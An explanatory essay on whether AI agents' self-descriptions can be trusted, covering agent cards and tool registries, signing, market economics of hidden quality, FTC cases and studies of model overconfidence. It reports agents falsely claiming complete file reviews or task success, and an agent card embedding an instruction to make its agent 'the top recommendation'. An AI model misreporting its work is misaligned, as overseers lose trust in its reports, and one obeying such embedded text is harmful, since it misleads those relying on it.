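# Should AI agents' claims about their own capabilities be trusted or certified?

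## What AI agents say about themselves and who relies on it

An AI agent is a language model joined to tools and instructions that let it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Firms and individuals now offer such agents to one another. An agent's provider also writes the description that others use to find it. The buyer who relies on that description may be a person, a company or another AI agent. Buyers usually cannot look inside the agent and seldom test it before giving it real work. Since the 1970s, economists have studied markets like this, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Their work bears on when a buyer can trust a seller's claims and when it is worth bringing in an outsider to check them.

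*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a hypothetical planning agent that has to produce a contract review. The planner searches a directory for another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses, which settle which party must cover the other's losses, and hires one that lists exactly that skill. Within seconds the hired agent returns a readable summary, which goes straight into the finished review. The summary is wrong because the hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of who indemnifies whom. The planner has no reason to check the summary, since it received no error message or malformed reply.

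### Three speakers

The planner could have drawn on three different parties for information about the hired agent's ability.

The model inside the agent could easily have estimated its chance of success on this particular contract, but language models are poor at estimating their own competence and tend to be overconfident. The provider, which wrote the directory entry, knows or could find out how the agent performs on real contracts, but it earns money when buyers choose the agent. The AI developer, which trained the underlying model, may have published test scores. Those scores measure the model in the developer's own set-up, and the provider has since added its own instructions and tools, and perhaps further training.

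*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists an agent's capabilities after such modifications among the things a buyer might want someone to vouch for. Chan and colleagues expect that verifying those capabilities would require analysing the agent's behaviour logs, and they consider doing so without exposing private data an unsolved problem.

Claims by providers, developers and models can go wrong for different reasons. A provider may exaggerate on purpose. A developer may publish an accurate score that does not apply to the agent being sold. A model's estimate of its own abilities can be badly wrong even if nobody lied, so a penalty for lying would not directly correct it.

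### Agent cards and tool directories

Two protocols carry most of the public descriptions discussed here. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool, such as a database or a calendar. Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, version 1.0 was finalised in March 2026 and the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. An agent that delegates work through A2A receives an agent card describing the other agent, but does not see that agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

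An agent card is a machine-readable file that the provider places at a fixed location on its web domain. Version 1.0 defines fourteen fields and requires eight of them: a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which to reach the agent, the accepted input types, the output types, a field called "capabilities" and a list of skills. Despite its name, the "capabilities" field records technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its results. Providers can describe the agent's competence only in free text, mainly in the skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description, optional tags and some sample requests. The contract agent's entry might have the name "Clause summary", the tags "legal" and "contracts", and the sample request "Who indemnifies whom in this lease?" Ghumare describes the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation". Mittal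 observes that the format has no field for how often the agent gets the answer right, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires.

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how another agent reads the card. A user gives the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, a task and the addresses of some candidate providers. The orchestrator fetches their cards and puts the free-text fields into its language model's context window, the text the model works from. The model then decides whether to call the advertised agent, and no human reviews the choice. If it does, the provider's agent carries out the task and sends back a result. A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so tasks are matched to agents by either a model call or the builder's own routing table, as Ghumare writes in the guide's second part. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification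 for a network of agents, warns implementers that a match in meaning can help locate a candidate but cannot prove that it has the declared capability. Promotional wording can also sway the choice, because the model reads the provider's text in the same context window as the orchestrator's instructions.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 web crawl for public cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The count is a poor measure of how many agents are in use. Many clients get their cards from company catalogues or have them written into their configuration, both of which the A2A Project describes in its guidance, and a search of public domains would miss those cards. But it does suggest that the open market in which strangers' agents hire one another was still very small.

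Two annotators read all 310 cards independently and agreed on 300. After discussing the other ten, they had labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One real card, for a crypto-analytics agent called Einstein, claimed "94.7% accuracy" and included the instruction that Einstein "should be the top recommendation". The annotators judged only the text and did not use any of the agents, so "benign" means that the text showed no signs of manipulation. They would probably have labelled the contract agent's card benign, since it lists one skill in plain words.

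Having a language model read the cards gave mixed results. GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the 28 doubtful cards and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every doubtful card but also wrongly flagged 45.7% of the benign ones. Even a perfect filter of this type would only remove manipulative text, so it would not separate honest providers from those that overclaim without it.

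Far more tools than agents are on offer. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws on 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. The official MCP registry lists servers, which are programs that each provide one or more tools. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counts 24,135 servers in the registry on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 thirty-nine days earlier. Publishers supply the entries themselves. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

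Afsar drew 400 servers at random from one installable type, which makes up roughly 30% of the registry, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of these, 48.8% started and answered, 13.3% required credentials, and 37.5% did not start. A single attempt will count some temporary faults as failures, so the true share of dead entries is probably a little lower. Still, the most basic claim of a registry entry is that it points to a working program, and that claim failed for a large part of the sample. The servers that ran advertised 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal error in its formal interface definition. Because every tool passed this check, a buyer cannot learn from it how well a tool works.

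A model chooses tools from their descriptions and cannot see the code, and MCP has no built-in check that the two agree. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code and found 1,907 mismatches, or 11.2%. The most common fault was overclaiming (35.4% of mismatches), where the description included a function that the code lacked. One tool was described as giving local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. People rechecked 400 of the verdicts, overturning 8 of 200 reported mismatches and finding 5 missed mismatches among 200 tools that had been cleared. If those error rates held for the whole set, the real number of mismatches would be nearer 2,200.

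Not all of these inaccurate claims are lies. Sometimes the code changes and nobody updates the description, or a developer describes what the tool is meant to do one day, but the effect on the buyer is much the same as that of a lie.

### A signed card can still be false

A2A lets a provider sign its card but does not require it. The provider's software puts the contents into a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and computes a signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the description or address since the card was signed. AG2, a framework for building agents, can run this check on every card a client loads, including those from a registry or a saved copy.

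Signing a card is worthwhile because it protects against one known attack, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address so that work goes to them. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key issued the text and that the text has not changed. The buyer must still find out whose key it is and then, as Ghumare stresses, decide whether to delegate work to that organisation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that even a legitimate, correctly signed card may contain deceptive claims about capability. If the contract agent's provider had signed its card, the planner would have had an authentic card and the same wrong summary.

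Authenticating the source of a claim indirectly encourages truthfulness, because buyers can sue, avoid or warn others about only those they can identify. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that even credit rating agencies could not function without legally defined identity and registration, and that AI agents still lack both. A digital signature partly fills this gap by tying a claim to a key. A false claim can then count against the key's holder, at least if the holder cannot discard the key and start again under a new name.

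### Capability as a probability

A card presents a skill as something an agent either has or lacks. Mittal instead uses the probability, written *r*, that the agent's result on a class of tasks is correct. This probability may depend on features of the input, such as its length or legal field, so in full it is *r*(*x*). The buyer sees only whether the card lists the skill, not the value of *r*.

Capability in this sense is an agent's probability of success on a stated class of tasks under stated conditions. If an agent summarises 95% of short contracts correctly and 60% of long ones, a buyer with equal numbers of each can expect 77.5% to be correct, and a buyer with only long contracts can expect 60%. The provider could test only on short contracts and truthfully publish "95%". The figure can also change with any of the conditions, which include the version of the model, the tools it may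 use and the time it has.

Small shortfalls in accuracy also compound when agents hire other agents. If a job passes through three agents, each right 85% of the time, and any one error spoils the result, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). This assumes the errors are independent. Agents with similar training often fail on the same inputs, which would raise the chain's accuracy somewhat above 61% but make a second opinion from a similar agent much less useful.

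### Hidden quality

Economists speak of hidden quality when the seller knows, or can learn, how good a product is and the buyer cannot tell before buying. Some agents' work is easy to check on delivery. Chan and colleagues give the example of a software agent, whose buyer can test the code it delivers without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. But to check a summary of indemnification clauses, someone has to read the contract, which is the work the planner was trying to hand off. Even a correct summary reveals little about the next one, since an agent that succeeds only 60% of the time will also get most tasks right.

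The damage can spread beyond one bad purchase. Reliability costs money for computation, testing and careful instructions. If a careful provider's card looks just like a careless provider's, buyers have no reason to pay more for it, so careful providers may stop investing in quality or leave the market. This is called adverse selection. Mittal argues that today's agent protocols push the market toward it. The argument rests on a model of incentives, and there is no data yet from a working market in agents.

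### Ways of vouching for an agent

Several words for backing up a claim circulate loosely, and they differ in who makes the claim and what the buyer gets to see.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model or the provider makes a claim without evidence | The card lists "summarises indemnification clauses" |
| Disclosure | The provider publishes information about quality, ideally with evidence that a buyer can check | The provider posts its 200 test contracts, the agent's summaries and the marking |
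| Rating | An outside party places the agent on a scale | A directory gives the agent four stars out of five for legal work |
| Audit | An outside party examines records or procedures against set criteria | An accounting firm inspects the provider's logs to see whether it ran the tests it reported |
| Certification | An outside party declares that the agent meets a standard | A trade body grants its mark to agents that pass 90% of its test cases |
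| Attestation | An outside party signs a statement of what it tested and found | A laboratory signs a statement that version 3.2 summarised 182 of 200 leases correctly on 1 June |

A provider can write "91% reliable" on its card as easily as "reliable", so the number makes the self-report more precise but does not make it checkable evidence. An AI developer's test scores are checkable evidence if anyone else can rerun the test, and a self-report otherwise. The word "certification" is also used in different ways. Chan and colleagues apply it to claims by users and deployers as well as outside auditors. For judging trust, it is better to separate interested parties from outsiders, and to call an outside party a certifier whenever it rates, audits, certifies or attests for the use of others.

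How far the contract planner, or anyone in its position, should rely on what it reads depends on two questions. The first is when a claim about an agent is believable based only on the provider's incentives and the evidence the provider chooses to show. The second is when an outside certifier improves matters if such claims are not believable. A certifier can spare a thousand buyers from each running the same test. But it also has to cover its costs and keep its customers, and Mittal concedes that a provider and a certifier can profit, at least for a time, by colluding. If the provider picks and pays the certifier, the planner also has to assess the certifier's interests before it can believe the provider's claims.

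## When a false claim costs nothing, and when it costs enough to deter

A provider can add a skill to an agent card for free, whether or not the agent has it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what can happen to a market when buyers cannot see quality and have no reason to believe sellers' claims about it. He used the example of used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

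### Akerlof's used cars

The argument assumes that owners know how good their cars are but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. It also assumes that an owner will keep a car rather than sell it for less than it is worth to them, and that owners cannot prove a car is good. This last assumption fails if sellers can show evidence that buyers can check.

In Akerlof's numerical example, put into dollars, cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only the owners of cars worth less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of cars worth more than $750 withdraw them, and the average car left is worth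 about $563 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nothing sells. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place.

Some of these premises fit AI agents better than others. Buyers of agents are at least as ignorant as buyers of cars. Providers may not know much more, since many will never have measured their agent's success rate. That would protect trade, because Akerlof shows that cars still sell if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality. Unlike a car owner, who gives up the car by selling it, a provider still has the agent after each task, so it will stay in the market as long as the price covers its running costs. The agents most likely to leave are those whose reliability makes each task expensive to run, and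 those whose providers can earn more from private clients who test before they buy.

### Why a listing cannot separate good agents from weak ones

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk if the message is free to send and nobody can check it. How much the receiver can learn depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

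*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can hardly monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. A provider that earns a fee for every task, even those it gets wrong, is in much the same position as Sally in the second case.

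Mittal's model applies this second case to agents. Suppose half the agents succeed on 92% of tasks and the other half on 55%. A correct result is worth $1 to the buyer, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Buyers would pay 92 cents a task for an agent they knew was good and 55 cents for one they knew was weak.

Mittal proves by contradiction that no listing can separate good providers from weak ones. Suppose buyers thought better of agents with listing A than of agents with listing B, and paid more for them. Any provider using B could switch to A for free and get the higher price, because buyers see only the wording. B was therefore never its best choice. The same reasoning applies to any two listings that buyers treat differently, including listings that state a precise success rate. Buyers must therefore hold the same belief about every agent, and the only belief that fits the facts is the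 average, 73.5%. Good providers get 18.5 cents a task less than their work is worth, and weak ones get 18.5 cents more.

Suppose a provider can turn a weak agent into a good one by spending 10 cents a task. No single provider is large enough to change the average, so it receives 73.5 cents either way and keeps only 63.5 if it spends the money. So no provider spends it, and before long every agent is 55% reliable and buyers pay 55 cents. If buyers could recognise reliability, spending the 10 cents would raise the provider's price by 37 cents.

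The damage grows when agents delegate to one another. Again assuming independent errors, the chain of three agents is right about 61% of the time when each step is 85% accurate, 78% when each is 92% accurate, and only 17% when each is 55% accurate. Mittal also gives a bound that does not require independence. The chain's chance of failing is at most the sum of the steps' chances of failing, so the 85% chain succeeds at least 55% of the time. If a check at each step of that chain catches and corrects half the errors, the success rate rises from 61% to 79%.

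In Mittal's simulation, half the providers start out investing in reliability, but almost none still do after a few rounds. The simulation involves no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures. Mittal acknowledges that the results illustrate what follows from these assumptions and do not measure any real market.

### How much a false claim has to cost

Claims can carry information when a false one costs more than a true one. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how this could work for education. Suppose able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1. A unit of schooling costs able workers 0.5 and the others 1, in effort as well as money. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the schooling and net 1.25. The others would net only 0.5 if they did the same, so they skip it and take the wage of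 1. Schooling therefore identifies the able workers even though, in this example, it teaches them nothing. It can also be wasteful. If half the workers are able and nobody goes to school, employers pay everyone 1.5, more than either group nets when schooling is used as a signal.

Mittal derives a similar condition for agents. Let *g* be what a weak provider gains by passing as a good one, which is 37 cents a task in the example. Let *c* be the extra cost a weak provider bears to keep up the claim. If good providers can prove themselves for free, a weak provider does better by being honest when *c* is greater than *g*. If the proof costs a good provider 10 cents, *c* only needs to exceed 27 cents, because the weak provider must also pay the 10 cents. These are expected costs, so a $1 penalty that follows one false claim in ten counts as 10 cents.

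Some penalties will be too small to meet this condition. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analysed markets where lying carries a penalty and quality varies continuously. Almost every seller exaggerates, so buyers discount their claims, and a seller who told the truth would look worse than it is. Buyers can still tell the weaker sellers apart, but the best sellers' claims cluster at the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate. As the penalty for lying rises, claims become less inflated and more informative. A modest penalty may therefore still do some good, even though in Mittal's model, which has only two kinds of agent, agents switch abruptly from dishonesty to honesty at *c* = *g*.

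### Trial tasks

Buyers can also take the initiative. Rothschild and Stiglitz's 1976 work on insurance introduced screening, in which the less informed side offers terms that lead the other side to reveal what it knows. In *Silver Signals*, Riley (2001) gives the example of insurers that charge less per unit of coverage if the customer accepts a deductible and so pays the first part of any loss. That offer appeals more to people who expect few losses.

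The simplest way to screen an agent is to give it a task whose answer the buyer already knows. One task is not enough, since an agent that is right only 55% of the time will pass it more often than not. Requiring five correct answers in a row would keep out 95% of the weak agents in Mittal's example, but also about a third of the good ones. In a trial of 20 tasks with a pass mark of 16, about 98% of good agents pass and only 2% of weak ones do.

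But someone has to prepare and mark those 20 tasks. A company with thousands of leases to summarise could easily justify the expense, but the planner with a single contract could not. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect that people will use their existing agents to interview and test new ones, which would make trials cheaper. That would not provide correct answers for tasks on which the testing agent is itself unreliable. A provider also loses very little by failing a trial if it can move on to the next buyer, and about one trial in fifty would let a weak agent through.

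### Track records

A buyer that cannot test an agent in advance can still remember how it performed. Akerlof points out that a brand name lets customers retaliate by not buying again. A large company that puts its name on an agent therefore risks losing some sales of its other products.

Mittal estimates the value of a lost reputation as roughly *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *p* × *g*, where *p* is the chance that buyers catch the provider in a given period and *g* is the provider's gain from the false claim. *δ* is the weight the provider gives to income one period later, and is close to 1 for a patient provider. If *δ* is 0.9, the expected loss exceeds the gain once *p* is above about 11%.

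However, this formula overstates the deterrent for a provider whose agent really is weak. It counts the premium *g* as a loss when buyers catch the lie, but an honest provider of a weak agent would never have earned that premium. If buyers respond to a false claim only by paying 55 cents from then on, the provider gets the price it would have had anyway, plus whatever it made from lying in the meantime. Lying is then profitable no matter how likely buyers are to find out.

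For reputation to deter a weak provider, buyers have to treat a known liar worse than an honest weak agent, for instance by refusing to hire it again. If all buyers refuse, and running costs are negligible, a 7.5% chance of exposure in each period is enough to deter a provider whose *δ* is 0.9. For a less patient provider, with a *δ* of 0.5, the chance would have to be 67%. Mittal's formula better fits a provider that could deliver 92% and is tempted to switch to a cheaper model, because that provider has a premium to lose.

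To refuse to hire a provider again, buyers must also recognise it, so a provider that can reopen under a new name has little to fear. Spence makes the related point that sellers who are rarely in the market have little reason to invest in a reputation. Buyers could protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but that would hurt honest newcomers too. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, expect adverse selection to be a particular problem when an agent is new and few people have used it. They also note that an agent can be copied and do many jobs at once. A good agent could therefore build a record quickly, but a bad one could also do many jobs before the first complaint.

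Deterrence also requires someone to complain. The planner never detected the error in its summary, so it would have recorded the job as a success. A rating based on records like that would mostly reflect how convincing the agent's work looks.

### Guarantees and bonds

Guarantees move the risk of bad work from the buyer to the seller, and Akerlof lists them first among the institutions that counteract hidden quality. A guarantee costs a weak agent more because it pays out more often. Suppose an agent can charge 92 cents a task with a guarantee and 55 cents without one. An agent that succeeds on 55% of tasks pays compensation on the other 45%, so it is worse off offering the guarantee if the compensation is more than about 82 cents. An agent that succeeds on 92% pays on only 8% of tasks and gains from offering the guarantee at any compensation up to about $4.62.

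Buyers can get much the same effect by letting providers choose how they are paid. They could offer every provider either 55 cents a task, whatever the result, or 98 cents for each correct result. The good agent's provider would expect about 90 cents a task from the second offer and would take it. The weak agent's provider would expect just under 54 cents and would prefer the flat fee. This is screening in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, since providers reveal their agents' quality by choosing.

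Both arrangements depend on somebody noticing the errors. If buyers discover only one error in ten, the compensation must exceed $8.22 to deter the weak agent, even though the task sells for less than a dollar. The two sides also need a way to settle disputes, because a buyer who can claim compensation has a reason to call good work bad.

A dishonest seller can also break a guarantee. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Air AI, which had promised full refunds to customers who did not earn a set amount, typically two or three times what they had paid. The FTC (2025) alleges that the company rarely honoured the promise and often stalled customers before it stopped replying. A bond would have been harder to escape, because the seller hands over the money in advance and loses it if the claim proves false. Mittal suggests that agents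 could stake part of their budget in this way. The bond would protect the buyer, up to its full amount, if the seller refused to pay or ran out of money. But a misread indemnification clause could cost the buyer far more than any provider would stake on a task worth a dollar.

### Legal penalties

The law can punish sellers for claims they make only in advertising. DoNotPay sold an online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) approved a final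 order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay also needs adequate evidence before it can again market its service as a match for a human lawyer.

This complaint is a useful model for claims about agents because the absence of testing was central to it. An agency can establish that a company has no test results much more easily than it can measure how often a chatbot gets the law right. The same standard would require a provider that advertises 91% reliability on an agent card to have some basis for the number. But DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

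The Air AI case shows how little money a successful action may recover. The company claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives and that buyers could earn large sums using its services. According to the FTC, these claims were false or unsupported, and some customers lost as much as $250,000. CFO Dive reported that customers lost roughly $19 million in total, according to the complaint. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment, most of which it agreed to suspend because the company and its operators could not pay. They are to pay $50,000, about a quarter of one percent of the alleged losses.

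The settlement also bans Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate support. A judge must sign it before it takes effect. The FTC's case page still listed the matter as pending in May 2026. That may not mean the settlement was still unsigned, since the page for DoNotPay has the same label and its order is final.

A larger fine does not further deter a seller who has no money to pay it. The ban may matter more, because the people who ran Air AI cannot escape it by registering a new company. Still, the FTC sued about two and a half years after the earliest alleged claims, and the defendants were named people in the United States whose customers had lost large sums. A regulator seems very unlikely to pursue an anonymous provider over a bad summary that cost 92 cents. Legal penalties are probably most useful against larger, identifiable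 companies that have assets to lose.

### When cheap talk is still informative

Mittal's proof assumes that every provider wants buyers to think as highly of its agent as possible, which is too pessimistic for some markets. A provider that has to give refunds, answer complaints or pay for computing time on failed tasks does not want work that its agent cannot do. It might like buyers to overrate the agent somewhat, but not enormously.

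In Crawford and Sobel's model of this case, vague claims can be believable when precise ones are not. Suppose that agents' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that each provider wants buyers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Precise claims would not work, because providers would add 10 points, buyers would subtract 10, and providers would then add 20. But two broad labels can work if providers call agents below 30% "basic" and the rest "advanced". Buyers will then take "basic" to mean 15% on average and "advanced" to mean 65%. A provider whose agent succeeds 20% of the time wants buyers to believe 30%. "Basic" falls 15 points short of that and "advanced" overshoots it by 35, so the provider honestly chooses "basic". If providers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even two labels would not be credible.

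Evidence from real markets suggests that free messages do convey information. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less to sell quickly. A patient seller has no reason to copy them, since it would only attract lower offers. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* describes an experiment in a large online labour market that let employers state how much they were willing to pay for more experienced workers. Its model shows that such messages can be informative under certain conditions, because workers can use them to decide where to apply and how much to ask for.

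In both cases the message concerns what someone wants, and different people benefit from sending different messages. The same is true of much of an agent card. A provider whose agent handles only English leases gains little from attracting French merger agreements, so buyers can usually believe what it says about the type of work its agent does. That may be one reason nearly nine in ten of the tool descriptions Shi and colleagues examined matched the code. But almost every provider wants buyers to think its agent is accurate, and a provider that gets paid even for wrong answers has no reason not to overstate that accuracy.

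Repeated trade brings the buyer's and provider's interests closer, as long as the buyer eventually learns which results were wrong. A law firm that sends the same agent fifty leases a week and has a lawyer read some of the summaries can give weight to the provider's claims, because the provider would lose a valuable customer by misleading it. The contract planner was hiring an unfamiliar agent for one job and did not intend to check the result. It could reasonably take "summarises indemnification clauses" as a sign that the agent worked on contracts, but not that it would summarise this one correctly.

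## Whether an AI agent knows what it can do

Penalties for lying do little to prevent false claims that a provider sincerely believes. Suppose the contract agent's provider never tested it, but asked the agent how often it summarises indemnification clauses correctly. The agent answers 92% when the true figure is 55%, and the provider copies 92% onto the card in good faith.

A guarantee would still compensate buyers for errors they noticed, but they could no longer use it to tell which agents are good. At the prices used earlier, an agent earns 92 cents a task with a guarantee, before any compensation, and 55 cents without one. If the compensation is $1, this provider offers the guarantee because it expects to keep 84 cents a task. It actually keeps 47 cents, less than the 55 cents it would earn without the guarantee. The provider may eventually learn this from the compensation it pays, but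 until then buyers will wrongly take the guarantee as a sign that the agent is good.

An agent can also give a false account of work it has just done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read, so they didn't have to guess at intent. In 67.9% of runs the agents skipped at least one file entirely, and in 80.4% of those runs the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34 of 59.

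A buyer who has the log can catch statements like these, but an agent that did the work and misjudged the result is harder to catch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the false claims it collected as overstating the task's success. In one case, the agent's database code passed two tests and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped a type of table that the tests did not cover. The log would show two passed tests, which is consistent with the agent's report.

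### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities of success match its actual success rates. If a well-calibrated agent gives each task in a large group an 80% chance of success, it will pass about 80% of them. Discrimination is how well an agent's estimates separate the tasks it will pass from those it will fail.

Suppose agents A and B each summarise 100 contracts and get 60 right. Agent A gives every summary a 60% chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help identify the 40 wrong summaries. For this reason, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that calibration alone can mislead. Agent B gives a 95% chance to each summary it gets right and 85% to each one it gets wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, but its estimates average 91%, 31 points above its actual success rate.

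A lawyer with time to check 40 summaries could find every error by checking the 40 to which agent B gave its lowest estimates. With agent A, the lawyer would have to pick 40 at random and would find about 16 errors. After seeing enough results, B's buyer could also learn that "85%" means "probably wrong". Learning to correct A's estimates in this way would not help its buyer choose which summaries to check.

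Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and agent B scores 1. To measure calibration error, researchers group tasks by stated probability and average the gaps between estimated and actual success rates, giving larger groups more weight. The error is 0 for A and 0.37 for B.

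### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

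The second experiment offered each model a series of nine contracts. Correct code earned $1, faulty code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model could solve half the tasks, so on average it would break even by accepting every contract and earn 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could solve. Before each new offer, the model received its results on the contracts it had accepted. Its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

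Even so, every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions roughly made sense given their own estimates. Each model tended to accept contracts when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and decline them when it was below, with some caution about risk. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, accepting one of these contracts is reasonable because the expected gain is 60 cents. But if its true chance is 40%, it will lose 20 cents on average.

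Overconfidence of this kind also makes penalties for failure less effective. A risk-neutral agent that correctly estimated its chance of success at 40% would decline the contract once failure cost more than 67 cents. If it believed its chance was 80%, it would keep accepting until failure cost more than $4. A penalty that large would also deter it from tasks that it rated at 80% and would have passed.

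In the third experiment, ten GPT and Claude models worked on 499 real software problems and estimated their chances of success again after each use of a tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at estimating their chances than the others. Barkan and colleagues switched this reasoning off in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

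### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. For each task, one agent wrote the code and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some the work in progress, and some the finished change. Another group was told to look for bugs in the finished change before estimating.

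| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, chance could easily shift a success rate by about nine points, but not by the 34 to 55 points between the estimates agents made after the work and their actual success rates.

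The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Three quarters of the way through, the estimates averaged 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, the latter below Opus's actual success rate. They fell by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail, so the drop brought the average closer to the actual success rate but did not show which attempts would fail.

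The agents were poor at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, and no better at judging their work afterwards. From before the work to after it, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse with more information because plausible-looking code reassured them when they reviewed it. The data are too limited to establish this. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

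Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates, sometimes for good reason. One reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. Another, told to look for bugs, noticed that a later step would discard the new data and gave the change a 25% chance, and it did fail. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction only made it sound less sure. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding instruction. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

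### Models released since

These models are now several generations old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a small preliminary study in which newer models rebuilt existing programs and then guessed their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when its real score was below 50%.

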